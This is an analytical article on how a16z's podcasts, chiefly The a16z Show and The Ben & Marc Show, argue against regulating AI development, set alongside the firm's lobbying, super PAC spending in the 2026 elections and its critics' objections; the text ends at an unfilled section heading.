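# The a16z Podcast and The Ben & Marc Show in the politics of AI regulation: influence, criticism and forecasts

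## The two podcasts and their argument against AI regulation

Andreessen Horowitz is an American venture capital firm, which raises money from investors to buy stakes in young companies. In its short name, a16z, the 16 stands for the letters between the first and last of the full name. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, launched the firm with Ben Horowitz in 2009. By early 2025 it managed more than $40 billion, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford that interviewed Andreessen. Andreessen sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS.

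The firm has made most of its case on AI policy on two of its own podcasts. The a16z Show, formerly the a16z Podcast, is its main interview programme. The Ben & Marc Show consisted mostly of the two founders talking to each other. On both, people from the firm have argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how AI models are built. This position puts a16z in a coalition of investors, companies and officials who oppose rules on AI development and separate AI laws in each state. AI safety advocates are on the other side of the debate and want rules or tests to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

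The firm also lobbies and is a large donor to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them). Some of the people who make the podcasts also take part in the lobbying or political giving.

### From interview programme to daily network

The a16z Podcast began as a programme about technology and business. In a16z's April 2014 episode *Engineering a Revolution at Work*, the software executive Steven Sinofsky discussed how cloud-based office tools change managers' work. Eighteen months later, in *A Podcast about Podcasts*, Hoover, Mars and colleagues (2015) discussed how listeners find shows and how companies might use such an intimate medium. One of the guests was Erik Torenberg, who now runs the firm's media operation.

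The Ben & Marc Show started on 2 August 2023 with an episode on the film *Oppenheimer* and communism. The firm's own list, a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, has 31 episodes up to 26 November 2025, not counting one duplicate entry. Judging by titles, four are mainly about technology policy, all from during or just after the 2024 presidential campaign (2 April, 16 July, 5 November and 12 November). Another four cover related subjects (the arms race in robotics, Chinese manufacturing, defence and the politics of media), and including them brings the share to about a quarter. The other episodes cover Hollywood, universities, the birth of Netscape and startup advice, and feature guests such as the record producer Rick Rubin, so the description "political podcast" fits the show only around the 2024 election.

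The founders continued their conversations after the last episode on the list. On 15 January 2026 they spoke with Torenberg and the writer Packy McCormick for a16z's *Ben & Marc* (2026), which kept the old name in its title but came out under The a16z Show. In February the firm released a talk by both founders on media strategy the same way. The Ben & Marc Show had in effect become an occasional feature of the larger programme.

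By then the larger programme had changed. Torenberg, who had founded the media company Turpentine, was a general partner at a16z by the time he joined the firm's founders on *New Media* (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025), an episode about the decline of the established press. That year he built the firm's New Media team. *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's purpose as giving startup founders what they need to "win the narrative battle online". The team makes launch videos, places staff inside companies the firm has invested in, and lets those companies use the firm's channels. It also increased the podcast and the newsletter to five editions a week each, to make the channels a habit for their audience.

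That statement is a sales pitch to entrepreneurs and does not mention regulation. The daily schedule exists primarily to promote the firm and its companies, and policy episodes reach listeners through the same channels. The firm added another in April 2026, when Andreessen, Torenberg and the host Theo Jaffee introduced Monitoring the Situation, an always-on channel on the social network X, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026). The guest list favors opponents of AI regulation but includes others. Later episodes include the case against a pause in AI development, Sinofsky's complaints about the language of AI safety, and an interview with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about advanced AI.

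### The argument, step by step

*The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), an episode of The a16z Show posted on 6 September 2025, contains the fullest statement of the firm's position. Matt Perault is the firm's head of AI policy and Collin McCune its head of government affairs, so Torenberg was interviewing the colleagues who take the firm's case to lawmakers. a16z prints a notice under its episodes that the views belong to the individuals and not to the firm, but this is hard to take literally here because both guests spoke throughout about what "we" want.

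"Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, an essay dated 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set the interests of startups against those of "Big Tech" incumbents and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Perault and McCune applied the idea to AI.

In the conversation transcribed in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault summarized the firm's position as "regulate use, do not regulate development", and complained that nearly everyone hears only the second half. By regulating use, he meant acting against people who use AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. McCune said he could not think of a portfolio company for which the firm was arguing for zero regulation. Perault added a commercial reason to believe them. The firm's funds run for ten years, he said, and products that cheat people or damage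 communities would be bad for returns over that time.

Perault's examples are all existing bodies of law, so the formula largely means enforcing them, although he said it leaves lawmakers much room to act. In *Steven Sinofsky*, an episode of 27 July 2026 (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Sinofsky leaned further toward relying on existing law. He argued that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they did not yet understand, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI.

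Whether this works depends on where the danger arises. If a swindler clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the law can punish the swindler, and regulating the model's developer adds nothing. Safety advocates worry more about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its own developer cannot control. Punishment after the fact does little good in those cases, and the obvious precaution is to require testing before release, which on a plain reading regulates development. The firm's ten-year horizon gives it a reason to want products that people trust, but most of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on people who are not its investors.

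The podcasts also argue that rules on development favour the largest companies. In *Politics & the Future of Tech*, the episode of 2 April 2024, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) argued that Big Tech's political interests often conflict with a good technological future, and called for decentralised AI. The essay three months later described the mechanism as regulatory capture, in which an incumbent helps to write rules that it can afford to follow but a newcomer cannot. In September 2025 McCune said that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules written for a compliance department of a thousand. Perault said that many of the firm's companies have no general counsel and no head of policy. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House negotiated in 2023 with a handful of AI companies, with no startup present.

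Perault had often heard the reply that small companies could be exempt. Officials tell him not to worry because a proposal would cover only three or five or seven developers. He answered that the firm does not want a market with so few. It hopes to fund startups that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, and an exemption that ends when a company reaches the frontier is of limited use to them. That answer is coherent, but it makes the argument narrower than the image of a startup in a garage suggests. Perault said that a startup at the frontier needs data, computing power and very expensive talent. A company able to pay for those can probably pay for some lawyers too, and neither guest estimated how much a rule would add to its costs.

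Open-weight models, which the firm usually calls "open source", are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They let a startup build on a capable model without paying to train one. McCune said that people were still suggesting state bans on them, and he linked the issue to licensing, the idea that a developer should need government permission to build a frontier model. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that the United States had opened two or three new nuclear plants in the fifty years since it set up its regulators, and that nobody had intended this. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, an episode from the month before, had also objected to equating open source with nuclear risk.

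McCune's comparison leaves out construction costs and weak growth in demand for electricity, which also held back nuclear building. Perault conceded that by 2025 few people still wanted licences, so part of the argument opposed an idea that had little support left. Open models were still in dispute. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, posted 26 July 2026), Horowitz responded to a growing push to restrict them. He called open source critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would follow if a few frontier labs came to dominate. The main difficulty for his side is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so if it turns out to be dangerous, regulating its use means finding every user.

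State laws multiply the compliance problem, by Perault's account of startups, because a company of a few engineers has nobody to follow each legislature, while a large one has a department for it. The last part of the September 2025 episode covered the division of labour between Washington and the states, and the aftermath of a failed attempt in Congress that summer to suspend state AI laws. McCune blamed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for much of the debate in the states and for some of what he called bad bills there. The coalition's preferred remedy is preemption, a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

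Federal preemption could still leave states some role in regulating AI. When Perault listed the laws that should govern harmful use, he included state civil rights and criminal law. The dispute is over state rules for model developers, and the effect of preempting them depends largely on what Congress would put in their place. A single national standard would still bind developers while freeing startups from having to comply with differing state laws, whereas preemption without a standard would remove the state rules and replace them with nothing.

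The last step in the argument is about China, and it extends the case from startups to the national interest. McCune described what would have happened if the United States had treated AI as it treated nuclear power: "We lose to China." He tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's because the companies it backs will supply jobs and military technology. He admitted that people in about half the offices he visits want him shown out.

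The podcasts also cite China in their argument for open models. Torenberg recalled the early fear that publishing models would hand them to China, and said that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with strong open models, had shown that China had the technology anyway. Horowitz went further in The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz* (2025), released on 27 November. According to the episode's description, DeepSeek's models now run inside every major American company and university lab, and their weights carry values that will shape how devices everywhere treat subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The description gives no figures for how widely the models are used. Someone who fears Chinese AI could just as well want American labs to guard their best models closely and the government to check that they do, so rivalry with China does not by itself support the firm's policy.

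### The episode of 16 July 2024

The founders brought this argument into the 2024 presidential campaign in the best-known episode of The Ben & Marc Show. The firm's website titles the episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), while podcast apps list it as episode 17, *The Little Tech Agenda* (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024). It came out eleven days after the essay, in which the two had promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party.

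Now they chose one. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, as Fortune reported the next day, and he apologised to his mother. (Published transcriptions differ in small words. In Fortune's version they "had to do it"; the passage that Lopatto (2024), in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, quoted has "have to".)

AI was one of three main grievances, alongside cryptocurrency and tax. The founders spent nearly 20 minutes on AI, about 15 on crypto and 13 on tax policy, according to the timestamps that The Ben & Marc Show (2024) posted on YouTube. But according to Fortune, the "final straw" for Andreessen was the Biden administration's proposal for an annual 25 per cent tax on unrealised gains for people worth more than $100 million. Unrealised gains are increases in the value of assets their owner has not sold. Andreessen said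 the tax would make startups implausible and end venture capital. The endorsement is therefore poor evidence that AI policy alone moved the firm towards Trump.

Their complaint about AI centred on Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than a set number of mathematical operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Andreessen foresaw "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies like the oil exporters' cartel, and wondered whether ignorance or malice lay behind it. He also said White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, but others dispute his account.

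Mike Masnick, a technology writer and critic of the firm, transcribed the longest published passages for Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). In them, Andreessen says that he and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump ten days earlier at Bedminster, Trump's golf club in New Jersey. Andreessen then reads out the AI passage of Trump's platform: "We will repeal the dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation". The platform instead supported AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Horowitz calls it a good plan.

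Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the exchange he transcribes doesn't show this. Andreessen says that they discussed these topics with Trump and "confirmed all this", which is consistent with Trump agreeing at dinner to a text that already existed. The recording is good evidence that the founders had three hours with Trump and that AI came up, but the quoted exchange doesn't establish who wrote the passage.

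The contrast with Biden was partly about access. The founders had met his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but they said of meeting the president himself, "We attempted and failed." They had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who was pursuing crypto companies as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had enlisted a colleague who shared Gensler's office at MIT. Techdirt presents the lack of access as the founders' real motive. It may have been one motive, but they also talked about policy at length and in detail, and people who believe a policy will ruin them generally try to see whoever is in charge of it.

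Horowitz preferred Trump's thinking because it was simpler. He said Biden's staff had a complicated model of the world in which startups would not matter and only a few companies could build large models. By his account, Trump thought that AI was very scary but that America had to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz argued that regulation should wait until something happens that needs it. He compared acting sooner to hearing of the first automobile, imagining that someone might build one that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control, and responding "so we're going to just outlaw cars now". He said that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience, and that fear of it would meanwhile deprive children of AI tutors.

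The comparison makes the order look harsher than it was, since the order asked for reports and banned nothing. It also treats sentience as the worry, though most safety advocates are concerned with what a system can do, sentient or not. The two sides have a serious underlying disagreement about how much time legislators will have. Cars improved over decades, so legislators could watch the accidents and respond with licences, speed limits and seat belts. Horowitz's advice is sound if AI develops slowly enough for them to do the same. His opponents think the first bad accident could be too large, or the next model could follow it too soon, for a legislature to catch up.

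The founders returned to AI policy on 5 November, election day. A week later they celebrated the result and discussed the rightful role of regulation in *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). No later title on The Ben & Marc Show's episode list is mainly about technology policy. Perault joined the firm that November, and from 2025 the firm covered the subject on The a16z Show.

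## Audience, access, lobbying and election money

In a 2026 guide to its New Media team, a16z reported a million podcast downloads a month, a million followers on X, 250,000 subscribers to its daily newsletter and 160,000 followers on Instagram. The guide is a pitch to startup founders, and the numbers are meant to impress them. Downloads also don't measure how many people listen, because many apps fetch each new episode whether or not anyone plays it.

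The firm gives no breakdown by episode. If the show still releases five episodes a week, a million downloads a month is roughly 45,000 per episode. New episodes get fewer than that, because some of the downloads are of old ones. Policy episodes could get many more or many fewer downloads.

Even exact audience figures would not show who in Washington listens. An audience of 45,000 is a tiny share of voters, but it could matter a good deal if 200 listeners worked for congressional committees. The guide approvingly quotes a definition of "Insider Media" in which principals talk to principals and the public "is never the audience being catered to". But the insiders it describes are mostly founders, investors and engineers, and it gives no count of officials.

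### Guests and former colleagues

At least one senior official came on the show while in office. In a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), posted on 3 November, Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg talked with Sacks, who then ran AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House. In the episode's description, a16z promises an account of the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies and calls open source "America's secret weapon". Both points are part of the firm's own case on AI regulation. The firm reran the conversation on 16 July 2026 as one of its "most-discussed" of the past year. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) lists federal versus state regulation among the conversation's subjects.

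By then Sacks had left for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June. Andreessen is also a member. The interview shows that Sacks thought the show's audience was worth an appearance. It is weak evidence that the show influenced him, because he seems to have already agreed with the hosts.

Some of the firm's former staff worked on policy more directly. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at a16z for four years and then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that he worked on a national framework for regulating AI and announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram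 Krishnan is stepping down* reported that he planned to start an outside institution and continue influencing AI policy from there. Axios identified a remaining aide, Baasch, as the person continuing the White House work, which included pushing Congress for preemption.

The Revolving Door Project also lists Scott Kupor and Peter Bowman-Davis. Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, became head of the Office of Personnel Management. Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow, was acting chief AI officer at the health department before joining OpenAI in March 2026. Kupor's office manages the federal workforce and has little to do with AI rules, so counting former staff overstates the firm's reach on this subject. An administration that wanted light regulation would also hire people who already believed in it, so a job at the White House doesn't prove that someone takes instructions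 from an old employer. But until the summer of 2026, the firm's lobbyists could take their case to a former colleague.

### The first outside call

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (10 February 2026) cites current and former aides who said that White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly make a16z their "first outside call" when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. They call Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, who argued its case on The a16z Show in September 2025. According to the Revolving Door Project, one former White House official said that McCune had a veto over any AI proposal.

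The White House disputed this. Its spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump and his advisers listen to business leaders but that only Trump can veto policy. Desai's exact wording is uncertain because *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) is a translated copy of the Bloomberg article, reposted by a crypto exchange. McCune likewise said that Trump alone had made the administration's AI policy. Desai and McCune had reasons to play down the firm's role, and an unnamed former official may have had reasons to play it up. The claim about phone calls is more believable than the claim about a veto because it is modest and several aides made it. A veto would also only stop proposals, while the firm's main goal in Congress was a new law.

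Using official filings, the Revolving Door Project counted $6.24 million of federal lobbying by a16z between 2023 and 2025, and another $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Birnbaum and Seddiq put the 2025 spending at $3.53 million, more than half the three-year total and double the 2024 amount. Other venture firms spend far less. Partway through 2025, when a16z had spent slightly more than the venture industry trade association's $1.4 million, The American Bazaar put General Catalyst's spending at $500,000 and Sequoia Capital's at $120,000.

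a16z's lobbying expenses look small beside those of the technology giants. Eleven of the largest technology, social media and AI companies, with their main trade associations, spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In the first quarter, a16z spent about a thirtieth of that group's quarterly average. If aides do call McCune first, it is not because the firm outspends everyone else on lobbyists.

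Not all of this money was spent on AI. The filings give a single total covering all subjects, and the firm also lobbies on cryptocurrency, defence and health care. Raab Government Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026), which took effect on 1 June, lists only one bill, which concerns digital assets.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the firm's allies in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI. The first attempt was a provision in Trump's tax bill that summer. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child-safety groups defeated it. In December the allies tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. A senior Republican aide said that McCune was the first person outside government to get a call about the plan. McCune backed it and helped coordinate with Sacks, the House majority leader Steve Scalise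 and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI regulations, in the words of the Revolving Door Project. A president cannot repeal a state law, so courts or Congress would have to resolve any disputes the order started.

It is uncertain how much of the order came from a16z. A source close to the White House said that the firm helped to draft it, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq. The Revolving Door Project, citing the same reporting, says only that the firm helped influence its contents. Both accounts rest on one anonymous source. The order's legal reasoning is some evidence of the firm's involvement, since Birnbaum and Seddiq trace it to an argument that a16z had promoted. That argument relies on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine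 courts infer from the Constitution, which bars states from unduly burdening trade between states. The firm concluded that states may not regulate a national AI market. But a government lawyer looking for grounds to attack state laws might have chosen the same doctrine independently.

Later that month the firm published a plan for federal legislation that would preempt state laws and set a limited national standard. The plan would require developers to disclose information such as a model's intended use and its protections for children, and would otherwise punish people who misuse AI. Two congressional aides said leading Republicans had taken the plan as their starting point. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes the firm on state laws, objected that the disclosures covered only the most basic information.

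The firm also lobbied in the states, with mixed results. According to the Revolving Door Project, it paid a California lobbying company $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In New York, the firm lobbied on the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after a16z, OpenAI and other companies had got it significantly narrowed.

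In 2026, two groups backed by a16z disagreed over SB 315, Illinois's equivalent of the RAISE Act. An affiliate of Leading the Future supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg thought the firm was hedging. Another possibility is that the two groups have other backers, who disagree.

### Leading the Future

The super PAC network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Much of that must have been pledges, because the network's haul by the end of the year was $50.8 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) took that figure from federal filings, which also show $12.5 million each from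 Andreessen and Horowitz. The founders later doubled their gifts. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* records $50 million in four donations, all from individuals at a16z and none from the firm itself. (The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from the firm and $25 million from Andreessen, which probably counts some of the money twice.)

Larger totals for the firm's political giving include other causes. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reported a New York Times count of more than $115.5 million for the election cycle. The Revolving Door Project counted $47.5 million in donations from the firm to the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates by 1 July 2026.

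Fairshake was also the model. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that a group of this kind builds a very large fund, spends it against candidates who favour regulating the industry, and rewards friends in both parties. The fund can have an effect before the group spends it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone he spoke to knew about the $100 million and compared it to a dragon that could turn on them at any time.

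The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million in support. (Sledge, working from federal records, put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, somewhat less than Stan's figures add up to.)

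Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin point out. Leading the Future had kept a legislator who wrote one AI law out of Congress, but had not gained an opponent of regulation there. Other legislators may still have learned that writing such a law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Money alone does not explain the defeat, though, because Public First spent nearly twice as much on Bores's side.

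Donors began to pull back in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff. This seems to have been a second gift, since *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) still listed $25 million from Brockman and his wife in November. Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted donating at all. The super PAC reported no new donations for the third quarter.

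### Safe seats and close races

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that voters' anger about AI data centres helped them in important races. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the race, though Gage found only $3.2 million of this in federal records by 6 November. Graham lost, as did the network's candidates for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. By Gage's count, those were the only other competitive races the network entered that month.

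Most of its general-election money had gone to safe seats, where it did win. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, explained in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) why such wins mean little. White counts races in which a super PAC's candidate was already the favourite separately from the rest. Fairshake had told an industry newsletter that it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also found that about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

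Those numbers are for crypto, but White reached the same conclusion about the AI super PACs. They won every race they were always going to win, but most of their money in competitive races was spent on losing candidates. This method measures power over elections but not gratitude, and a member of Congress who would have won anyway may still take a donor's call.

Gage put spending by groups on the safety side at $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million by opponents of regulation. The first figure combines groups worried about catastrophic risk with populist groups that mainly want to make it politically damaging for candidates to take AI companies' money. It leaves out $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First's nonprofit arm. According to Sledge, Anthropic had stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's gifts on elections.

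Published totals vary because they cover different committees and dates:

| Amount spent | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Mid-October 2026 | Hashim and Irwin |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Late October 2026 | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs on both sides | 6 November 2026 | Gage |
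| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November 2026 | Stan |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together | 13 November 2026 | White |

It is harder to explain why the $28.4 million for Leading the Future alone in October is more than Gage's $27.9 million for the group's entire side three weeks later. Some spending must have been counted differently.

The safety side's results were better, but they don't clearly show that its money worked either. Public First's Democrats won, but its Republicans mostly lost. Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The same is true of Leading the Future's three defeats,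 since all three candidates were Republicans.

### Linking a policy to a podcast

No official in the reporting on a16z's influence says that a podcast episode changed a decision, and the reporting contains no example of wording that appeared on the show before it appeared in a bill or an order. Without evidence of either kind, it is hard to credit a podcast with a policy. Aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq about phone calls, meetings and help with drafting. The closest they came to describing a role for podcasts was their account of a two-hour dinner in late 2025, at which Andreessen talked to the Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Mike Lee, mostly about books and podcasts on AI that interested him. Birnbaum and Seddiq do not say whether any of the podcasts were the firm's own.

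McCune made the case against state laws on the show in September 2025, Sacks appeared in November and Trump signed the order in December. This sequence does not establish that the show influenced the order, because McCune and Andreessen were making the same argument elsewhere. McCune was also phoning Republican aides that winter, and Andreessen told followers on X in November that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". In 2024, too, the founders had dinner with Trump before the episode in which they endorsed him.

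A podcast could still make the firm's other channels of influence more effective. An aide who has heard McCune explain the firm's position at length may need less persuading when he calls, and an official who shares the firm's views can address the technology industry in a friendly interview. Interviews with congressional staff could test this. There is little sign of persuasion among the wider public. By Gage's count, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

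## What critics say and how the firm answers

### Investments and opinions

a16z owns stakes in companies that AI rules would bind, and it broadcasts opinions about those rules. It has backed Elon Musk's xAI, the model developer Mistral AI and the chatbot company Character.AI, as TechCrunch (2024) pointed out. People at the firm do not hide the interest. Martin Casado, a partner who fought California's SB 1047, admitted in December 2024 to a bias on AI regulation, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. He also said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation.

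*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), from the AI campaign group The Midas Project, surveys 18 of the firm's investments. They include companion apps linked to suicide, gambling platforms, financial companies implicated in fraud, and a site hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96 per cent of them aimed at identifiable women.

Doublespeed, another of the 18, got $1 million from a16z's Speedrun programme in October 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts from a bank of real phones. The accounts search and scroll like a person before posting adverts, so that the platforms do not detect them. The company has called itself "the only VC-backed bot farm in America". Its founder, Zuhair Lakhani, told an interviewer that the kind of supplement adverts he used to aim at old people should be illegal, but Johnston reports that Doublespeed has also advertised supplements.

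Johnston picked the 18 companies for their notoriety, so the survey cannot show how common such companies are in the portfolio. The "hundreds of millions of dollars" involved would be at most about 2 per cent of the $40 billion the firm managed in early 2025. Still, the survey weakens Perault's argument that ten-year funds give the firm a reason to avoid products that cheat people, because it includes Doublespeed, whose business is deceiving people.

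The survey is weaker evidence about why the firm opposes rules on development. A law requiring safety tests for frontier models would barely affect a bot farm, but punishing harmful uses, as the podcasts recommend, could close one down. Johnston answers that some of these products exploit gaps in existing law, which legislators might never fill if a16z gets its way. Perault's examples on the podcast are all existing laws, so they don't address this point.

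Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* even accuses the firm of opposing a Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) that prevents outright fraud. Perault says the firm wants the agency to prevent fraud. A financial motive for opposing enforcement does not prove that the firm has opposed it.

a16z did not respond to Johnston, but its people have defended the underlying policy on AI + a16z, another of its podcasts. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Casado, Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, argued that lawmakers should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. They said that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date, and that uncertainty about them already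 discourages companies from releasing open models. These arguments are right or wrong whoever profits from them. But the advice to wait has a catch: developers hold much of the information about the risks, and reporting and testing rules are one way of getting it out of them.

Andreessen has been less willing to set motives aside when talking about his opponents. In 2023, on the a16z podcast Bio Eats World, he compared the campaign for AI rules to the campaign for Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). He said Prohibition had the support of "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol did harm, and bootleggers, who stood to profit from a ban. By this test a16z is a bootlegger too, because it invests in AI companies and stands to profit from defeating AI rules. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he answered the charge of promoting views that raise the value of his own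 investments by saying that he avoids naming specific companies. That is a weak safeguard, since a rule on open models would affect a whole class of his investments at once.

Most of this criticism concerns the firm, but the podcasts' own failing is inadequate disclosure. The notice under a16z's episodes links to a list of investments, but the list omits companies that have not given permission, and listeners cannot tell from the notice which holdings a given policy would affect. Hosts could fix this with a sentence at the start of each policy episode.

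### Friendly interviewers

A host who works for the firm is also unlikely to press its partners very hard. Kyle Paoletta makes a broader version of this complaint in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*, a December 2026 feature about podcasts that AI insiders make for each other. Paoletta opens with All-In, hosted by David Sacks and three other venture capitalists. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030, the hosts wondered aloud whether Coxon was part of a plot. Paoletta also discusses TBPN, which OpenAI bought in the spring for more than $100 million.

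The feature presents The a16z Show as a source of "grandiloquent pronouncements about the utopian possibilities of AI", made by a firm with billions of dollars in AI startups. This describes the show's tone and ownership, but not how its hosts treat guests. All-In's behaviour isn't evidence against a16z either, and the same caution applies to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong that rebuts an All-In episode point by point.

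a16z's own catalogue is better evidence. When the subject is AI policy, people from the firm often interview each other, as Torenberg did with Perault and McCune in September 2025. A reporter would probably have asked those two for the estimate of a startup's costs that they never gave. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault did have an outside guest, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. But they discussed the constitutional limits on state AI laws, a subject on which the firm was already campaigning, and the firm's summary of the episode sets out its own position.

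The show does book guests who disagree with its allies. In a16z's *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media*, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who had argued in public before, set out competing ideas about journalism, privacy and how to establish what is true. But that conversation was about media, and the policy episodes would benefit more from an opposing guest.

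The founders have a case for bypassing reporters. In their 2025 episode on new media, Horowitz and colleagues described 2017 as the year when relations between technology companies and the press broke down, and argued that podcasters now set the agenda instead of pundits. Long recordings benefit the public because they preserve what powerful people said at length and in their own words. Critics make good use of them, since anyone can check what McCune said to Torenberg, unlike what he tells a Senate aide on the phone.

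The founders' later media advice is mostly about winning. According to a16z (2026), their February talk on the firm's media strategy covered why offence beats defence and why speed wins. But listeners need someone to slow the speaker down so they can judge whether an argument is sound.

Some outsiders have interviewed the firm's representatives about policy. In CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026), Gregory Allen asked the two about the firm's entry into politics, its position on state and federal rules, and how to make sure that AI benefits society. Both guests had the experience to handle hard questions. Ramaswamy had spent more than a decade at the Justice Department, and Perault had been head of global policy development at Facebook. Perault also discussed transparency rules and the thresholds at which regulations start to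 apply in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

Outside interviewers are not always disinterested. The Free Press disclosed in its introduction to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, a two-hour interview from December 2024, that Andreessen and his wife had been small seed investors in the outlet.

### Access or policy

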